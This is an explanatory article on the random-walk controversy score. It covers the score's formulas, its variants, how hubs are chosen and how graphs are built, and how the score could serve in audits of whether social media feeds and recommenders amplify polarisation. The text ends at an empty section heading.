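# Random-walk controversy scores as a test of whether feeds and recommenders amplify polarisation

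## What the controversy score measures and what a feed audit has to show

The random-walk controversy score (RWC) is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how sharply a social network splits into two camps. It is high when a random walk from one connected account to the next tends to reach prominent accounts in the camp where it started. Computer scientists devised the score in the mid-2010s to find contentious topics on Twitter. Researchers have since applied it to simulated recommender systems, the software that selects what each user of a platform sees. An auditor could use it on a live platform to test whether a feed deepens a division among its users. A high score alone would not show this, because a network can split for reasons unrelated to the feed. The score also does not measure whether people see only one side or dislike each other.

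### Graphs, random walks and hubs

A graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) joining some of them. In a graph of a social network, the nodes are usually accounts, and an edge can stand for any relation the analyst chooses, such as one account following, replying to, or retweeting another. To retweet a post on Twitter (now X) is to pass it on to one's own followers. An interaction graph is one whose edges record things users did. The degree of a node is the number of its edges, so an account that hundreds of others retweet has a high degree in a retweet graph.

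A random walk starts at a node, follows one of that node's edges at random to a neighbouring node, and repeats. If two groups of accounts have many edges within each group and few between them, a walk that starts in one group will usually take many steps to reach the other.

To compute RWC, the analyst splits the accounts into two sides and marks the highest-degree accounts on each side as hubs. Walks then start from random accounts on both sides and stop at the first hub they reach. In a divided network, walks from one side rarely reach the other side's hubs, and the score is close to 1. The score is near 0 when walks end at the other side's hubs about as often as at their own. It is negative when users are more likely to reach the opposing side's hubs than their own (*Separating Polarization from Noise*, 2021).

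The hubs stand in for authoritative voices, so *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2017) presented the score as capturing the chance that a random user meets authoritative content from the other side. Its graphs recorded retweets and follows, but not which posts appeared on users' screens. A retweet implies that the user came across the post, but a retweet graph leaves out everything the user saw and scrolled past. Treating the score as a measure of exposure therefore assumes that content reaches people along the same edges along which they endorse or follow each other, and a ranking algorithm can break that assumption.

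### A tool for ranking topics

Kiran Garimella, Gianmarco De Francisci Morales, Aristides Gionis and Michael Mathioudakis developed the random-walk controversy score (RWC) on Twitter data from 2015, publishing a first version at a conference in 2016 and the longer journal article later. Most earlier studies had examined a single known controversy, typically an election, and had relied on expert knowledge such as lists of partisan blogs. The four researchers wanted a method that would work on any topic without such knowledge. They defined a topic by a hashtag and closely related hashtags, represented each user who posted about it as a node, and in their main graphs connected two users if at least two retweets had passed between them. They reasoned that people on the same side of an argument endorse one another, so a controversial topic should produce two loosely connected clusters. On twenty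 hand-picked topics, RWC separated the controversial from the uncontroversial better than the other measures they tested.

*Exploring Controversy in Twitter* (Garimella, Mathioudakis and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a website, intended for journalists and social scientists, that scored trending hashtags and let visitors sort them by controversy. Garimella and colleagues scored 924 trending hashtags over roughly three months in 2015, and most scored around zero. A hashtag about the burning of black churches in the United States scored 0.332, one about an English football match scored 0.314, and #nationalfriedchickenday, where meat eaters and vegetarians argued, scored 0.393. The score measures whether a conversation has two clusters. It doesn't measure what the clusters disagree about or how much the disagreement matters. Its inventors designed it to sort topics, not to judge an algorithm.

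### Four things that go by the name of polarisation

RWC measures structural division, in which few connections run between the two sides of a network. Exposure segregation is the degree to which the content people see comes mainly from their own side, and measuring it requires a record of what the feed displayed. The spread of opinions, which political scientists treat as part of ideological polarisation, is how far apart people's views lie. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Researchers traditionally measure it by survey, for instance by asking how respondents feel about people with opposing views or whether they would want such a person as a colleague or friend (Hohmann and Coscia, 2025, *Estimating affective polarization on a social network*).

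Opinions can become more extreme without any change in the network's structure. Hohmann, Devriendt and Coscia (2023), in *Quantifying ideological polarization on a network using generalized Euclidean distance*, generated random networks without communities and gave each node an opinion between −1 and +1. Most opinions were near the middle at first. In successive versions, the researchers moved them towards the two extremes but kept the network structure random. Their own measure, which takes opinions as an input, rose almost fourfold. RWC showed no statistically detectable change, because it is calculated only from the edges and a division of the network into two halves, and in this test neither depended on how extreme the opinions were. An auditor who relied on RWC alone would have missed the shift towards extreme opinions.

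Structural segregation can also change without a change in affective polarisation. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 and simulated a switch to a chronological feed. When every user received the new feed, structural segregation fell in every simulated run, whereas field experiments that gave real users a chronological feed have found no detectable change in affective polarisation. This contrast is only suggestive, because the experiments took place in the United States and the simulation measured structure by the overlap between the audiences of politicians and news outlets rather than by RWC.

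### What a recommender does

*Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a report for the British regulator Ofcom, describes the steps that most large platforms follow to recommend content. The system first filters out available content that breaks the platform's rules. From the remainder it selects candidates that the user may like and ranks them by predicted interest. It then partly reorders the list, for example to separate similar items. The predictions draw on what similar users have engaged with (collaborative filtering), on the features of items the user engaged with before (content-based recommendation), or, in practice, on a mixture of the two.

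For an audit it matters a good deal what the system recommends:

- **Accounts to follow.** When users accept these suggestions, the follow network itself changes, and a structural score can pick up the change directly. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021) used RWC for this purpose, in simulation.
- **The next item.** A video site or a shop suggests what to watch or buy after the current item. The natural object of study is a recommendation graph, in which each item points to the items the system suggests next. Dash, Mukherjee and Ghosh (2019), in *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems*, proposed auditing recommenders through networks of this sort.
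- **An order for posts.** A ranked feed can alter what people see without altering a single follow. It may also bring in strangers. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, confirmed that X's algorithmic feed reordered posts and added posts from accounts the user did not follow.

The last of these is the hardest to see in a follow graph, at least at first. Its effect can appear there later, because people start to follow accounts that the ranking showed them. Gauthier and colleagues observed this among users who moved to the algorithmic feed.

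How a recommender selects posts may also affect when a network segregates. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) used simulations of 500 users to compare a recommender that chose posts by closeness of opinion with one that favoured accounts sharing many connections with the user. When social influence and the rewiring of ties were about equally strong, the opinion-based recommender tended to segregate the network before opinions moved apart. With the connection-based recommender, opinions tended to move apart first. If real platforms behave at all like this, a structural score measured on a single date could be taken early in one process and late in the other.

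Language models widen what a feed can do. They can rank candidate posts according to an instruction such as "prefer constructive discussion", which the operator can change by rewriting a sentence. They can also summarise twenty posts in one paragraph, so that the user may never learn which accounts wrote them, and they can generate new material without a human author. Ranking leaves the accounts and their posts in place, so the graph keeps its usual meaning. Summaries and generated text are a bigger problem for RWC, because it needs accounts as nodes and prominent accounts as hubs.

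### Why one high score does not implicate the feed

If an auditor computes an RWC of 0.6 for a platform, the feed may be driving the sides apart, having no effect, or keeping them from splitting further. People's choices about whom to follow and what to share can divide a network on their own.

The data used to develop RWC illustrate this. According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter's main timeline showed posts from followed accounts in reverse chronological order until the company introduced personalised ranking in 2016. The controversial topics of 2015 therefore received high scores before the main timeline ranked posts by predicted interest. Twitter did have other algorithmic features, such as trending topics, so the example does not rule out all algorithmic influence.

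Comparison with offline life supports the same conclusion. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) found that American social media users form politically homogeneous networks, but that these are less segregated than offline surroundings in the US. Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, modelled 100 users spread over 20 online communities with no recommender. At each step, one user met ten others from the same community and left for a random new one if too few of them shared the user's opinion. The communities became almost completely segregated even when users required only about 12 per cent of those they met to agree with them. Törnberg expects this mechanism to operate in bounded groups such as forums and thinks it unlikely in follower networks, which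 makes it an unlikely explanation for a split on X, but the model does show that one can infer little about an algorithm just from seeing that a platform is divided.

An auditor needs to measure amplification, which requires comparing the feed with an alternative. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) found people using the word for reach relative to some alternative design, for mere distribution, and for content that users did not ask for. Only the first use yields a quantity that distinguishes one feed design from another. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) defines amplification more tightly, as the change in distribution under one algorithm compared with an alternative, with user behaviour held constant. The alternative is the baseline feed, which is what users would have had without the ranking under audit, such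 as a chronological feed or a random selection of posts.

The score of 0.6 has to be compared with a baseline. If a chronological feed would also have produced 0.6, the ranking adds nothing to the division. If it would have produced 0.3, the ranking adds a great deal, and if 0.75, the ranking reduces the division. No baseline is neutral, however. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often and, as Howard and colleagues point out, accounts in nearby time zones. A claim that a feed amplifies division is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline, as in "amplifies relative to a chronological feed".

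Stray and colleagues also argue for counting impressions (the number of times the feed showed an item) rather than likes or shares, because these reflect user behaviour more than they reflect the algorithm. This favours computing RWC on an exposure graph, whose edges record whose posts the feed showed to whom and how often, rather than on the retweet graphs of the original work.

### The steps of an audit

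An audit of this kind has six steps. The auditor first builds a graph of what the feed showed to whom, then divides the users into two sides and computes the score. Fourth, the auditor subtracts the average score of randomised networks with similar features, since a network can score above zero without any real division. Fifth, the auditor repeats the whole procedure for the baseline feed and takes the difference. Sixth, the auditor checks the result against evidence other than the score, such as other measures of division and, if the claim concerns what people think or feel, surveys of the users. Published work with RWC has mostly used retweet graphs and simulations, so the full sequence is a proposal for live feeds and not yet an established practice. The first step may well be the hardest for an outsider, because the platform usually holds the record of what a feed displayed.

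## How the score is computed

Computing RWC requires a graph whose accounts are divided into two sides, X and Y. The calculation is short, and an auditor can do it by hand for a simple feed. Published versions of the score differ, sometimes by enough to halve the result, so an auditor has to state which version they used.

### From random walks to a number

The procedure of Garimella and colleagues has four steps:

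1. Mark the *k* accounts with the highest degree on each side as hubs.
2. Pick X or Y with equal probability and start a walk at a random account on that side.
3. Follow edges at random until the walk reaches a hub of either side, and stop there.
4. Repeat many times, noting the side on which each walk started and the side on which it ended.

These records yield four probabilities of the form P_AB, which is the probability that a walk started on side A given that it ended on side B. The score is

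RWC = P_XX P_YY − P_XY P_YX

The formula compares two probabilities for a pair of finished walks drawn at random, one that ended at a hub of X and one that ended at a hub of Y. P_XX P_YY is the probability that both walks started on the side where they ended, and P_XY P_YX is the probability that both crossed over. The score is the first probability minus the second, so it is 1 if no walk crosses and −1 if all of them do.

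Each probability is the chance that a walk started on a particular side, given where it ended. Garimella and colleagues chose this form so that the score would not depend on how many walks each side's hubs attract. Walks start on either side with equal probability, which keeps a large side from outweighing a small one.

Forward probabilities are easier to reason with. Let *a* be the probability that a walk from X ends at one of X's hubs, and *b* the probability that a walk from Y ends at one of Y's. Suppose 100 walks start on each side. Then 100*a* walks from X and 100(1 − *b*) walks from Y end at X's hubs, so

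P_XX = *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*) and P_YX = (1 − *b*) / (*a* + 1 − *b*)

The same reasoning for Y's hubs gives

P_YY = *b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*) and P_XY = (1 − *a*) / (*b* + 1 − *a*)

Putting these into the formula produces a short form:

RWC = (*ab* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)) / ((1 + *a* − *b*)(1 − *a* + *b*)) = (*a* + *b* − 1) / (1 − (*a* − *b*)²)

When the two sides behave alike, *a* equals *b* and the score is 2*a* − 1. A score of 0.6 then means that 80 per cent of walks end on the side where they started, and a score of 0 means that half do.

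The short form also reveals a weakness in the score. Suppose that every walk from X ends at X's hubs, and that four in five walks from Y end there too. Then *a* = 1, *b* = 0.2 and RWC = 0.56. A network in which 78 per cent of walks from each side end at that side's own hubs gets the same score. But it would be odd to describe the two sides of the first network as equally closed off, since most walks from Y end at X's hubs. An auditor can avoid the confusion by publishing *a* and *b* next to the score.

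### A feed worked by hand

In an invented example, a feed has two sides that mirror each other. Its exposure graph has weighted edges from viewer to author, so each step of a random walk amounts to picking one of the posts a user saw and moving to its author. Of the posts shown to an ordinary user, 70 per cent come from hubs on the user's own side, 10 per cent from hubs on the other side, and 20 per cent from ordinary users on the other side.

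A walk from an ordinary user in X reaches one of X's hubs at the first step with probability 0.7. With probability 0.2 it moves to an ordinary user in Y. Because the sides mirror each other, a walk from that user ends at Y's hubs with probability *a* and at X's hubs with probability 1 − *a*. Therefore

*a* = 0.7 + 0.2(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* = 0.75 and RWC = 0.50.

Suppose the platform changes its ranking so that posts from own-side hubs replace half the posts by ordinary users on the other side. The shares become 80, 10 and 10 per cent, so *a* = 0.8 + 0.1(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 0.818 and RWC = 0.64. Compared with the old ranking as the baseline feed, the new ranking amplifies division by 0.14 on this scale.

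The first feed showed nobody any posts by ordinary users on their own side, which is unrealistic. To allow for such posts, let *h* be the share of posts from own-side hubs, *o* the share from other-side hubs and *c* the share from ordinary users on the other side. Whatever remains comes from ordinary users on the same side. Solving for *a* as before gives

RWC = (*h* − *o*) / (*h* + *o* + 2*c*)

The share from ordinary users on the same side does not appear on its own in this formula, because a step to such a user leaves the walk in the same position. Consider a feed with 35 per cent own-side hubs, 5 per cent other-side hubs, 10 per cent ordinary users on the other side and 50 per cent ordinary users on the same side. Its score is 0.50, the same as for the first feed, but own-side accounts supply 85 per cent of what people see, compared with 70 per cent in the first feed. A feed can therefore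 make exposure much more segregated without changing RWC. An auditor could detect the change by computing the plain share of own-side posts from the same exposure graph.

### Sampling walks and the faster restart version

No such equation is available in advance for a real graph, so the direct method is to simulate walks. Garimella and colleagues ran 10,000 walks per graph in their early work. If half of 10,000 walks start on each side of the first invented feed, the standard error of the score is about 0.009. With 100 walks it would be about 0.09, which is large enough to hide most differences between two feeds.

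Published runs are consistent with this estimate. The *Random Walk Controversy* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, compares code by one of the score's inventors with a newer program that runs many walks at once. The two programs' scores differ by less than 0.01 on five of the original Twitter topics. On the graph for #gunsense, a hashtag about gun violence, the newer program took 221 seconds and the older one took 2,232.

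Some walks never reach a hub. In a directed network, a walk gets stuck at any account with no outgoing edge, and software may also cap the length of a walk. In an example from the documentation of another Python package, netseg's *Random Walk Controversy*, 2,336 of 10,000 walks on an artificial 200-node network visited no hub within the 20-step cap. The package issues a warning and calculates the score from the remaining walks.

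Discarding unfinished walks can bias the score, because longer walks have more chances to cross to the other side. In the first invented feed, a cap of one step would keep only the walks that went straight to a hub. Seven in eight of those reached an own-side hub, so the score would be 0.75 instead of 0.50. An auditor should therefore report the share of unfinished walks and raise the cap until the score stops changing. A higher cap will not help with walks that can never reach a hub.

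Garimella and colleagues also devised a version that needs no simulation. When a walk reaches a hub, instead of stopping it jumps back to a random account on the side where it began. To force the jump, they remove all edges that lead out of hubs. Personalised PageRank can then calculate the share of time that an endless walk of this kind spends at each node. (PageRank is the method Google developed to rank web pages, and "personalised" means that the walk restarts from a chosen set of nodes.) The analyst runs the algorithm once with restarts in X and once with restarts in Y, and uses the time spent at each side's hubs in place of the counts of finished walks.

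On the researchers' own datasets, the restart scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the sampled ones and were up to 200 times faster to compute. The restart method also handles walks that get stuck, by restarting them. A correlation that high means the two methods rank topics in nearly the same order, but they can still give different scores for a particular graph, and an audit depends on that score.

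Scores can differ because PageRank normally gives the walk a small chance of restarting at every step, even away from hubs, so long walks count for less. If that chance is 15 per cent, a common setting, the first invented feed scores 0.53 instead of 0.50. This difference is more than a fifth of the 0.14 increase produced by the change of ranking. It is safer to use one restart probability throughout and to check a few graphs by sampling.

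### Versions that share a name

The definition of P_AB varies in print. *Separating Polarization from Noise* describes it as the probability that a walk ends on side B given that it started on side A, which reverses the original condition. Under that reading P_XX is just *a* and P_YY is just *b*, and the score becomes

*ab* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1

This is the short form without its denominator. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.7, conditioning on the end gives 0.625 and conditioning on the start gives 0.60. The two scores are equal when *a* equals *b* and diverge as *a* and *b* move apart. In the lopsided network described earlier, where *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, they are 0.56 and 0.20 respectively.

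The disagreement persists in recent work. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of measures, also describes the probability as running from start to end, while netseg's documentation keeps the original condition. A verbal description may not match the code behind a published number, so an auditor comparing results with an earlier study should check that study's code.

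Restart formulas also differ in weighting each side by its share of the accounts. Suppose X has 90 per cent of the accounts, *a* and *b* are both 0.8, and walks from both sides spend the same total time at hubs. Weighting by size is then like starting 90 walks in X and 10 in Y. Of the 90 from X, 72 end at X's hubs and 18 at Y's. Of the 10 from Y, 8 end at Y's hubs and 2 at X's. So P_XX is 72/74, but P_YY is only 8/26, because 18 of the 26 walks that end at Y's hubs started in X. The score is 0.28, whereas equal weights would give 0.60.

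Garimella and colleagues had little reason to notice this, because they divided their graphs with METIS. *Retrospective Analysis of Controversial Subtopics on COVID-19 in Japan* (Miyazaki, Uchiba and colleagues, 2021) describes METIS as producing two clusters of almost equal size. The weights cancel when the two sides are equal, but they matter when an auditor divides users by opinion or party, because those camps are often unequal in size.

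The table shows the three versions on invented networks. For the restart version, walks from both sides are assumed to spend equal time at hubs and to restart only there.

| Version | *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.7, equal sides | *a* = *b* = 0.8, sides 90/10 | *a* = 1, *b* = 0.2, equal sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the end, equal weights | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Conditions on the start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
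| Restart formulas, weighted by size | 0.625 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The score's inventors used another formula in *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2016), a paper on recommending accounts across a divide. They added up the time that walks spend at hubs of their own side and subtracted the time they spend at hubs of the other. They did not turn these times into conditional probabilities, so the result also depends on the total time walks spend at hubs. The first invented feed would score 0.44 on this formula if walks restarted only at hubs.

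This formula also keeps the edges that lead out of hubs, which matters more for a study of recommendations. The 2016 paper works through a case of two separate star-shaped networks, each with one hub that all the other accounts endorse. It proves that, if the stars are very large, the single new edge that lowers the score most is one from hub to hub. With a 15 per cent chance of restarting at each step, that edge lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.51. In the version that stops walks at the first hub, the same edge has no effect because no walk leaves a hub, so the score stays at 1. If a platform began showing leading politicians posts by their counterparts on the other side, this formula could register a large fall in division and the other none.

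Choices outside the formula can affect the score as much as those within it. Garimella and colleagues obtained 0.77 for a network of Twitter users discussing the 2010 US midterm elections, while netseg's documentation reports 0.24 for retweets from the same elections. The netseg example follows the direction of the edges and takes each user's side from left and right labels in the data. Of its 10,000 walks, 8,154 ended prematurely, so the score uses only the remaining 1,846. The two calculations differ in several ways, and the published figures don't show which difference accounts for the gap.

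For networks with more than two camps, netseg can either compare each group with all the others or multiply the probabilities for every group together. On one artificial network of three groups, the first method gave 0.52 and the second 0.15, although the runs also had different limits on walk length. Scores for two camps and for three are not on the same scale.

An audit report should state which event P_AB is conditioned on, the weight of each side, the direction of the walks, any restart probability, and how the auditor treated unfinished walks. It should also state how many hubs the auditor marked and by what method.

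### Choosing the hubs

Garimella and colleagues gave no general rule for setting *k*. *Separating Polarization from Noise* used ten hubs per side for all its networks. In netseg, however, a value of ten means ten hubs in total. If the user asks for a balanced selection, the program takes five from each side. Otherwise it takes the ten highest-degree accounts in the whole graph, and most of them could belong to one side.

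As a network grows, a fixed number of hubs covers a smaller share of it, and RWC tends to fall for that reason alone. Adaptive RWC (ARWC) avoids this by making the number of hubs a fixed share of each side. A side with *n* accounts has *k* = *K* × *n* hubs, where *K* is the chosen share. *Separating Polarization from Noise*, which introduced ARWC, set *K* at 1 per cent. Its printed formula divides *K* by *n*, evidently a slip, since the result would be far less than one hub. The rest of the calculation is the same as for RWC.

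ARWC does not specify what share of accounts should be hubs. *DSP* (Preti, Riondato and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a measure without hubs, ran ARWC with 10 per cent of accounts as hubs. On a side with 2,000 accounts, that means 200 hubs, compared with 20 at 1 per cent. The name can also mislead, because *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* uses "A-RWC" for a different variant, "authoritative" RWC.

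Marking more accounts as hubs can raise or lower the score. The two invented feeds described earlier both scored 0.50, although one had no posts from ordinary users on the same side and in the other such posts made up half of what people saw. If the auditor also marks as hubs the ordinary accounts that wrote half of all ordinary users' posts, the two scores differ. In the first feed, other-side hubs now supply 20 per cent of posts and other-side ordinary users 10 per cent, and the score falls to 0.45. In the second, own-side hubs supply 60 per cent, other-side hubs 10 per cent and other-side ordinary users 5 per cent, and the score rises to 0.63. Because the scores moved without any change in the feeds, an auditor should compute the score for a range of *k* and check whether the conclusion holds.

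The original procedure allows a walk to start at a hub, where it stops at once and counts as having stayed on its own side. Preti and colleagues point out that this inflates the score, and that ten hubs among thousands of accounts were too few for the effect to show. The effect matters when *k* is large. If 10 per cent of accounts were hubs, the first invented feed would score 0.55 instead of 0.50. Excluding hubs from the starting points removes the inflation, and on random networks without real sides it brought the score back to about zero. Preti and colleagues do not consider this a full solution, because there is still no principled way to choose the hubs or their number.

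An account can have a high degree in an exposure graph because the feed showed its posts to many people, or because its owner scrolls a lot and sees posts by many others. Only the first kind of account resembles the authoritative voice that a hub is meant to represent. If edges run from viewer to author, the auditor should therefore rank accounts by incoming edges, as the 2016 work on connecting opposing views did in its endorsement graphs.

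### A score for a single user

A network-wide score does not show which users the feed has cut off from the other side. Garimella and colleagues proposed two scores for individuals. The simpler one applies RWC to a walk that starts, and always restarts, at a single user *u*. For a user on side X, it is

P(start at *u* | end at X's hubs) / (P(start at *u* | end at X's hubs) + P(start at *u* | end at Y's hubs))

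If equal numbers of walks end at each side's hubs overall, this ratio is the share of the user's walks that end at own-side hubs. Every ordinary user in the first invented feed would score 0.75. The paper introduces its user scores as running from −1 to 1, but this ratio runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

The other score uses distance. For each user, the analyst calculates the expected number of steps before a random walk reaches any hub of X, and does the same for Y. Each number is then converted to a rank, which is the fraction of accounts with a lower expected number. The score is the rank for X minus the rank for Y. If 10 per cent of accounts are closer than the user to X's hubs and 80 per cent are closer to Y's, the score is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. Anyone who uses this score should check the sign, because the paper's explanation gives users near X's hubs a value close to +1, the opposite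 of what its formula produces.

Garimella and colleagues tested the user scores against BiasWatch, a method that starts from hand-picked partisan hashtags and spreads labels through the network. The walk-based ratio gave almost the same results. They also compared their scores with human ratings of 500 randomly selected users on a five-category scale. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35, conventionally considered only "fair".

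The distance score did somewhat better at a related task, predicting which users would endorse each other. In the 2016 work on connecting opposing views, the researchers sorted users into ten bands by this score and used the bands to make the predictions. The median area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the best of five existing methods.

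For an audit, the distribution of user scores is more useful than any individual score. A feed could move some users towards the middle and others to the extremes without changing the average, and comparing the two distributions would show this. An individual's score is not a reliable measure of that person's opinions, because it matched human ratings only loosely.

### What the original tests support

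Garimella and colleagues tested RWC and other measures on twenty hashtags. They chose ten that they knew to be controversial, including ones about India's ban on beef, Benjamin Netanyahu's speech to the US Congress and the riots in Baltimore. The other ten covered entertainment and grave events that had caused little argument, such as the earthquake in Nepal and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. RWC outperformed the other measures in both retweet and follow graphs. Two measures from earlier studies barely distinguished the two groups of hashtags in the retweet graphs.

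The test was small, and the researchers had labelled the topics themselves. They had also used eight of the twenty hashtags while developing their measures. They acknowledged the risk that RWC might fit their examples too closely, and for that reason tried it on seven networks from other studies, which had already classified each one:

| Network | Nodes | Earlier classification | RWC |
|---|---|---|---|
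| Twitter politics, 2010 US midterms | 18,470 | Controversial | 0.77 |
| Retweets about gun control | 33,254 | Controversial | 0.70 |
| Retweets about two Brazilian football teams | 20,594 | Controversial | 0.67 |
| Links between US political blogs | 1,222 | Controversial | 0.42 |
| Facebook ties at a Brazilian university | 281 | Not controversial | 0.35 |
| Retweets about two New York sports teams | 95,924 | Not controversial | 0.34 |
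| Members of a karate club | 34 | Controversial | 0.11 |

The karate club is a standard example of a divided network, but it has the lowest score of all. Garimella and colleagues suspected that it was too small for a measure based on random walks. With ten hubs per side, 20 of its 34 members would be hubs. The political blogs are another textbook case of division, yet they score only 0.07 above the university network. The researchers suggested that linking to a blog takes more effort than retweeting, so the two kinds of edge do not mean quite the same thing.

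No single threshold classifies all seven networks correctly. A threshold between 0.35 and 0.42 gets six right and misses the karate club. It would also exclude two of the three trending hashtags that the researchers presented as controversial, those about burning churches and an English football match. Both scored below the uncontroversial New York sports teams. A threshold low enough to include them would also include the sports teams and the university.

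Even so, published studies have used fixed thresholds. Miyazaki and colleagues looked for divisive subtopics in Japanese tweets about COVID-19 from February to August 2020, using a threshold of 0.3 based on the original study. They left out networks with fewer than 800 users because smaller ones had given unreliable scores in preliminary experiments. To check the method, they picked five subtopics and stated beforehand which they thought were controversial. They expected vaccines and the government's travel subsidy to be controversial. Vaccines reached 0.801 in July, but the subsidy never passed 0.18. They expected deaths from the disease to be uncontroversial, and these scored 0.327 in February, 0.027 in March, 0.328 in April and −0.455 in July.

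Miyazaki and colleagues linked the months with high scores to real events, including Japan's first COVID-19 death and an official estimate of 400,000 deaths if the country took no action. They may be right, but they offered these explanations after seeing the scores. A subtopic that rises above 0.3, drops almost to zero and rises above 0.3 again within three months gives little support for using 0.3 as the boundary between divided and undivided networks.

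The evidence is more encouraging for comparisons between graphs built in the same way. Garimella and colleagues generated artificial networks of 2,000 nodes in two communities. RWC rose as they added edges within the communities and fell as they added edges between them. They also scored 56 daily retweet graphs from Venezuela around the death of President Hugo Chávez in 2013. RWC dipped on the day his death was announced, when many people, including some abroad, retweeted the same news, and rose again as government and opposition argued over the coming election. Over the whole period, RWC had a 0.944 correlation with a measure an earlier team had designed for those data. That measure was also calculated from the retweet graph, so the agreement shows that RWC tracked changes in the network, but not whether Venezuelans' opinions changed too.

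## Building a graph of what the feed showed to whom

An auditor can run the same random walk on a graph of retweets, follows, displayed posts or suggested videos, but the score measures something different in each case. An audit of a feed needs either a record of what the feed displayed or a graph that doesn't require a complete record.

### What a retweet graph leaves out

A retweet happens only if the feed shows a post to a user and the user passes it on. Users' choices can therefore keep a retweet graph almost unchanged even when the feed changes a great deal. Suppose a feed shows someone 100 posts from each side, and that person retweets 5 per cent of the posts from their own side and 0.1 per cent of the others. About 98 per cent of the retweets then go to the user's own side, although exposure was even. If the platform halves the other side's share of the feed, from 50 to 25 per cent,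 the figure rises only to about 99 per cent.

Researchers still use retweets for practical reasons. *Affective Polarization and Dynamics of Information Spread in Online Networks* (2023) reports that limits on Twitter's data interface made follow links very hard to collect, whereas retweets could be read from the data attached to each tweet. The paper treats a retweet as evidence that two users saw the same item at least once, which is a weaker assumption than that they agreed.

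Garimella and colleagues made a stronger assumption by treating a retweet as endorsement. They excluded quote retweets, in which the user adds a comment, and required two retweets for an edge because graphs built from single retweets had given unreliable results. When a topic covered several hashtags, both retweets had to use the same one, since counting any two added too many spurious links. The two-retweet threshold was a sensible way to remove noise when ranking topics, but in an audit it could also remove evidence of sharing across sides, because someone who shares a post from the other side only once leaves no edge.

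Each of their graphs also covered a single topic. The follow graph included only people who had posted about that topic, because friendships and other ties unrelated to the topic would have blurred the division. A feed covers many topics, so an auditor has to decide whether to score everything it shows or only the posts on one subject. A score for the whole feed might miss that the feed separates people over gun control if it mixes them on everything else.

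Garimella and colleagues also built graphs from content, linking users who had posted the same additional hashtag, the same web address or an address on the same site. These graphs were sparse, and the two sides overlapped heavily even on very controversial topics. A graph that combined hashtag use with retweets did no better. People who argue about a news story often link to the same story, so posting the same content is weak evidence that two users are on the same side.

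The choice of interaction matters as much. Garimella and colleagues cite work by Conover and colleagues on the US midterm elections, which compared two graphs of the same political conversation. It found a sharp partisan split in the retweet graph but none in the graph of mentions, where one user names another in a post. *Multifaceted polarisation and information reliability in climate change discussions on social media* (2024) also notes that mention networks often differ in structure from retweet networks. An auditor who reports a score without naming the type of edge therefore omits information that could reverse the conclusion.

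### The alternatives

The table compares a retweet graph with four alternatives.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Weights | Time window | One step of a walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweet graph | Accounts | Between accounts linked by retweets | None, or number of retweets | Days or weeks around a topic | To an account that endorsed the user or that the user endorsed |
| Follow graph | Accounts | From follower to followed account | Usually none | A single date | To an account the user chose to follow |
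| Exposure graph | Accounts | From viewer to author | Times the feed showed the author's posts | A fixed period, the same for the baseline feed | To the author of a post in the user's feed |
| Two-way graph | Users and items | Between a user and each item shown, in both directions | None, or times shown | The same as for an exposure graph | From a user to an item, or from an item to someone who saw it |
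| Recommendation graph | Items | From an item to those suggested next | Chance of a click, often by position | A single crawl | To the next item a user might open |

A follow graph records whom people chose to hear from. If a user follows nine accounts on their own side and one on the other, a random walk from that user crosses sides at the first step one time in ten. That probability stays the same even if the feed fills half the user's screen with posts from the one opposing account, because follow edges don't record how the feed ranks posts.

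In an exposure graph, the edge to the tenth account would have half of the user's total outgoing weight, so the walk would follow it half the time when leaving that user. Each user's outgoing weights are scaled to add up to 100 per cent when the walk chooses its next step, so someone who saw 10,000 posts counts no more as a starting point than someone who saw 100.

In a two-way graph, a walk alternates between users and the posts they saw. Suppose A and B are on one side and C and D on the other. The feed shows one post to A and B, a second to B and C, and a third to C and D. A walk from A goes to the first post, then returns to A or moves to B, so it stays on A's side. A walk from B goes to the first or second post with equal probability and ends on B's side three times in four. Averaged over all users, the chance of being on the starting side after moving from user to post to user is 0.875.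 If the feed then shows a fourth post to everyone, the chance drops to about 0.71. Unlike an exposure graph, a two-way graph gives heavy users more influence, because a walk is more likely to pass through people who saw many posts.

In a recommendation graph, the nodes are items rather than users, and the edges are the system's suggestions. If four of the five videos suggested beside each video come from its own side, a viewer who clicks at random has a 0.8 chance of staying on that side at each click, and a 0.51 chance of staying there for three clicks in a row. RWC can be computed on such a graph by marking the most frequently suggested items on each side as hubs. The score measures how the system has connected its catalogue, so cooking videos and football videos could score as high as two political camps if the system seldom suggested one beside the other.

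The time window needs as much care as the edges. A short window may give the graph few edges, and a long one may combine several versions of the ranking. A platform may deliver a post that the user never scrolls down to, so the auditor should say whether an edge means that the post was delivered or that it appeared on the screen. For reposts and quotes, the auditor also has to choose which of the two accounts receives the edge, since a feed may show a politician's words inside an opponent's mocking comment.

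### The missing second step

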